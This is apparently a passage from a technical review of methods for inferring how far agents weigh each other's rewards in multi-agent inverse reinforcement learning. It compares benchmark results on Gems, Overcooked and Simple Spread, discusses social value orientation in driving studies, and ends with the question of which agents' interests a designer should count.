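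Geary and colleagues add a bonus for observations that could change the car's expected payoff. With a generous driver (α = 0.9), the car nudged, saw the driver give way and merged ahead. With a selfish one (α = 0.2), it nudged, then tried to merge ahead and finally gave up. Trying to merge ahead has a payoff of −10 if the driver refuses to give way, so learning this way could be dangerous on a real road.

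### Gems, Overcooked and a four-car junction

The first tests of MA-AIRL, in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used two fully cooperative tasks and one competitive task, none of which combined cooperative and competitive motives. When three agents had to cover three landmarks, MA-AIRL scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random play. When a speaker had to guide a listener, MA-AIRL scored −12.73 and the experts scored −12.71. In the competitive task, Keep-Away, the MA-AIRL agent did as well against an expert adversary as the expert agent did.

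Haynam and colleagues built the game Gems to test mixed motives. Two agents move around a grid for 45 steps. Each can collect gems of its own colour for a reward of 1. Purple gems give each agent a reward of 6, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same time. The other two tasks were the four-car junction and Overcooked, the cooking game with a shared reward.

| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
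|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Joint-action IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Separate IQ-Learn for each agent | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

Joint-action IQ-Learn is a version of IQ-Learn whose Q-functions take every agent's action as input. In Gems, its agents generally went only for purple gems, and their return of 11.45 corresponds to about 1.9 purple gems per run. MAMQL's agents also picked up private gems on the way to the next purple one. If the experts made such detours, a policy that never makes them would make the experts look more cooperative than they were. But Haynam and colleagues judged the balance between purple and private gems qualitatively and don't report gem counts.

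We can learn less about the balance of motives from the other two tasks. In Overcooked, both cooks get the same reward, so their interests never conflict. At the junction, a collision reduces both cars' reward by 4, so selfish and considerate drivers both avoid collisions and differ only over who crosses first. A return close to the expert's shows that MAMQL's cars cross safely, but not whether their motives are selfish or considerate.

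MAMQL's learned rewards also had a much smaller mean squared error than those of the other methods, but rewards with a small error can still differ from the true ones in ways that affect behaviour. Each return in the table is an average over 1,000 test runs, but Haynam and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each method or how much the results varied, so retraining might change the gaps between methods. They also give the size of the Gems data set as 20,000 steps in one place and 20,000 episodes in another. An episode can last up to 45 steps, so this discrepancy matters a lot for their claim that MAMQL needs little data.

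### A later retest

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-AIRL and MAMQL with their own method, MA-UITD, and trained each method three times. In Simple Spread, two agents share a reward for covering two landmarks. In Simple Push, a "good" agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They also changed Gems so that a run ends as soon as an agent takes a private gem or both agents take a purple one, so scores from this version are not comparable with the earlier ones.

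| Method | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, good agent | Gems, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −21.59 | 0.72 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| MA-UITD | −21.85 | 0.59 | −7.32 | 2.95 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.14 | −0.04 | −7.89 | 0.52 |
| MAMQL | −28.10 | 0.47 | −7.44 | 2.59 |

In Gems, MA-AIRL's agents became wholly competitive and collected only private gems. Half of the gems the experts collected were purple, compared with 51% for MAMQL and 45% for MA-UITD. But MAMQL's share varied far more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points compared with 1.4 for MA-UITD.

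In Simple Spread, the cooperative task, MA-AIRL performed nearly as well as the experts, while MAMQL did much worse. The two agents in this task have the same true reward, but MAMQL inferred markedly different rewards for them. Haynam and colleagues had expected MAMQL to infer nearly identical rewards in a fully cooperative game.

The next table compares the learned rewards with the true ones. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation and then the Spearman, or rank, correlation.

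| Method | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, good agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-UITD | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.56, 0.37 | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.71, 0.32 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.64, 0.75 | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.58, 0.38 | 0.23, 0.15 |
| MAMQL | −0.14, −0.15 | 0.08, 0.00 | 0.00, −0.07 | 0.14, 0.17 |

In Simple Push, MAMQL's agents earned more than MA-AIRL's in both roles, although MAMQL's rewards had almost no correlation with the true ones.

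MA-UITD had the highest correlations in every environment, but its rank correlation in Gems was only 0.32. When Zhang and colleagues let the agents choose continuous movements, which the reported version of MAMQL can't handle, MA-UITD's rank correlations were between 0.29 and 0.39 in Spread and Gems and similar in Push. They attribute the low values to the many steps with nearly equal rewards, where a small error changes the order. That is plausible, but it also means the correlation depends little on whether the learned reward is much higher for a joint gem than for a private one, and that difference is what shows the balance of motives.

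The demonstrations in Gems come equally from fully cooperative and fully competitive experts, so a higher return does not always mean better imitation. Agents that always took the purple gem would earn 6 each, much more than the experts' 3.58, but would imitate them poorly. With continuous movements, MA-UITD earned 3.98 and the experts 3.34, which may mean that MA-UITD's agents cooperated too often.

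The mixture can also distort the inferred rewards. In a one-shot version of the game, two selfish agents each choose between a private gem worth 1 and a joint gem worth 6. If each expects the other to go to the joint gem, both go there. If neither expects it, both take private gems. When equal numbers of recordings of both kinds are pooled, an algorithm that averages over the partner's behaviour would treat each agent as going to the joint gem half the time, whatever the other does. It would then infer that a half chance of the joint gem is worth as much as a certain private gem, and so value the joint gem at 2 instead of 6. In the real game, agents can see where their partner is heading, which should reduce the error. Even so, the test measures how well a method reproduces two groups of experts with opposite habits, which is a different problem from inferring one agent's mixed motives.

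In Zhang and colleagues' study of five pairs of mice, the learned reward for being close to the partner was significantly higher for followers than for leaders at the short distance tested (P = 0.026). But the shared reward zone works like a joint gem, so even a completely selfish follower would have a reason to stay close. The learned reward depends only on the positions of the two mice and the distance between them. To find out whether a follower cares about its partner's reward, an experimenter would need a conflict between the two mice's interests, such as a zone that rewards only the leader.

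### Estimating the weight itself

None of these tests involves estimating w. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* estimates it by comparing how an agent behaves with different partners.

Suppose cook A sometimes passes ingredients to a partner. A may enjoy passing, or may dislike it and do it for the partner's sake. Let x be what A gains directly by passing. Partner B gains 4 from the ingredients and partner C gains 1. With β = 1, A passes 73% of the time to B and 38% of the time to C, so

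x + 4w = 1

x + w = −0.5

The solution is w = 0.5 and x = −1. A gives a partner's payoff half the weight of its own, and passing lowers A's own payoff by 1. With only one partner, there would be one equation and two unknowns.

The paper proves a general version of this for agents at a quantal response equilibrium. If every agent appears in two groups that pass the rank test, the engineer can recover each agent's w exactly from the recordings. The engineer does not need to know B's and C's payoffs in advance, because B's and C's behaviour is enough to infer them. The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and that A's w is the same towards everyone. People often violate the second assumption. If A had w = 0.5 towards B and 0 towards C, A would pass to C 27% of the time, and the engineer would wrongly infer w = 0.67 and a cost of 1.67.

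In random games with three players, the squared error in w was 0.024 for the paper's main method, 0.855 for MAMQL and 3.313 for MA-AIRL, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The main method used recordings from four groups, while the rival methods had the same number of recordings from only one. With one group, the main method's error rose to 0.352, so much of its advantage came from the variety of the data. The paper's slower method had an error of 0.059 even with one group. It assumes that agents play a quantal response equilibrium, which these simulated agents did.

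Errors in w matter when an engineer wants to change it. In a second test, the demonstrators were three selfish or slightly spiteful simulated cooks, with w between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred the cooks' own payoffs and used them to train AI partners with various chosen values of w. Partners trained on the main method's inferred payoffs helped the cooks more as w increased. With MAMQL's inferred payoffs, raising w did not help the cooks and sometimes made them worse off, because the payoffs the AI used to help them were wrong.

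In each of these papers, the authors' own method did best overall. Researchers usually know how to get the most out of their own method, and they choose the tasks. The results for MA-AIRL show how much this can matter. It scored almost nothing in cooperative Overcooked when Haynam and colleagues trained it, but nearly matched the experts in cooperative Simple Spread when Zhang and colleagues did. The demonstrators with known rewards were also all simulated. Real people may return favours, hold grudges or treat friends differently from strangers, which a fixed w doesn't describe.

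### Social preferences in driving

Researchers have also tried to infer how drivers take each other into account. *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) does not estimate w, but its simulations show why a single-agent method can miss it. Agent 2 likes to be near agent 1, and agent 1 gets a reward when agent 2 is close to a certain place, so agent 1 goes there and agent 2 follows. The true size of agent 1's reward was 25. The multi-agent method estimated it as 23.9, and the single-agent version estimated it as 0.

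The single-agent version treats agent 2 as an obstacle whose path does not depend on agent 1. Under that assumption, a reward for agent 2's position has no effect on agent 1's behaviour, so the recordings contain no evidence of it. The method would miss a weight on another driver's payoff for the same reason. It did better when two agents only had to avoid each other at a crossing, though it was still less accurate than the multi-agent method. The true collision penalties were −8, and the single-agent method estimated −6.1 and −6.3, compared with −7.1 and −7.3 for the multi-agent method.

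Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated an explicit weight for real drivers. They describe each driver by an angle φ, called *social value orientation*, and assume that the driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

so w = tan φ. They then predicted the paths of drivers in 92 merges on a US highway. The table gives the squared error in position, relative to a model that ignores interaction.

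| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed φ | 0.821 |
| Game with φ estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

Most of the improvement came from adding φ. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them.

Better predictions do not show that φ measures how much drivers care about each other. Neumeyer and colleagues note that this study inferred the drivers' rewards with the single-agent method, and errors in those rewards can carry over into φ. Suppose that forcing a way into a lane lowers the other driver's reward by 2 and, according to the model, lowers the merging driver's reward by 1 through lost comfort. A driver who does it anyway seems to have a w of −0.5 or less. But if that driver's own lane was about to end, merging at once may have been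 worth 3 more than the model assumed. The same choice would then fit any w up to 1, and the method would have mistaken a driver in a hurry for a hostile one.

*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver personal priorities and a separate weight on other vehicles, so two drivers with the same priorities can treat a merging car differently. However, the recordings may not be enough to distinguish a driver's priorities from that weight. Some measures also exclude competitive motives from the start. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), the reward to oneself and the reward to the other are always positive, so the angle computed from them stays between 0° and 90°, and a driver who enjoyed blocking others would still appear somewhere between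 selfish and altruistic.

### Whose interests should count

Suppose an engineer recovers the demonstrators' true rewards exactly, despite all these difficulties. The demonstrators are two selfish agents in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. They never help, and neither do agents trained on their rewards. Each agent gets 0, although each would get 2 if both helped. The learned reward equals the true reward and the Nash gap is zero, but an engineer who wanted the agents to help each other has still trained them on the wrong reward.

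The designer can fix this by giving each agent a w above 1/3, since helping is then worth more than it costs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) approaches the same problem by having players give away part of their rewards. If each player keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other, helping pays when

−s + 3(1 − s) ≥ 0

so each can keep at most 3/4. With three players who can each help only the next one, they can keep 3/5 if they divide the rest equally, or 3/4 if each gives it to the player who helps them. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to multi-step games.

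In this symmetric game, most designers would want both players to help. It is harder to say what they should want if A's help is worth 3 to B but B's help is worth only 0.5 to A:

| Who helps | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

A designer who wants the highest total payoff would have A help and get nothing back. One who cares most about the worse-off player would have nobody help, and one who values reciprocity might prefer that both help. All three can agree about what A and B want, so more recordings of A and B would not resolve their disagreement.

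Adding up the learned rewards gives some agents more weight than others. Suppose A puts weight w = 0.5 on B's payoff and B is selfish. The sum of their rewards is then A's payoff plus 1.5 times B's, so B counts for more because A is generous. If A were spiteful, with w = −0.5, B's payoff would count only half. To weigh the two equally, the designer has to separate each agent's own payoff from its concern for the other, then put the payoffs on a common scale, which behaviour alone does not provide.

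Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user of a self-driving car could set its φ. The user would then decide how much weight the car gives to other drivers' interests, without those drivers' input.
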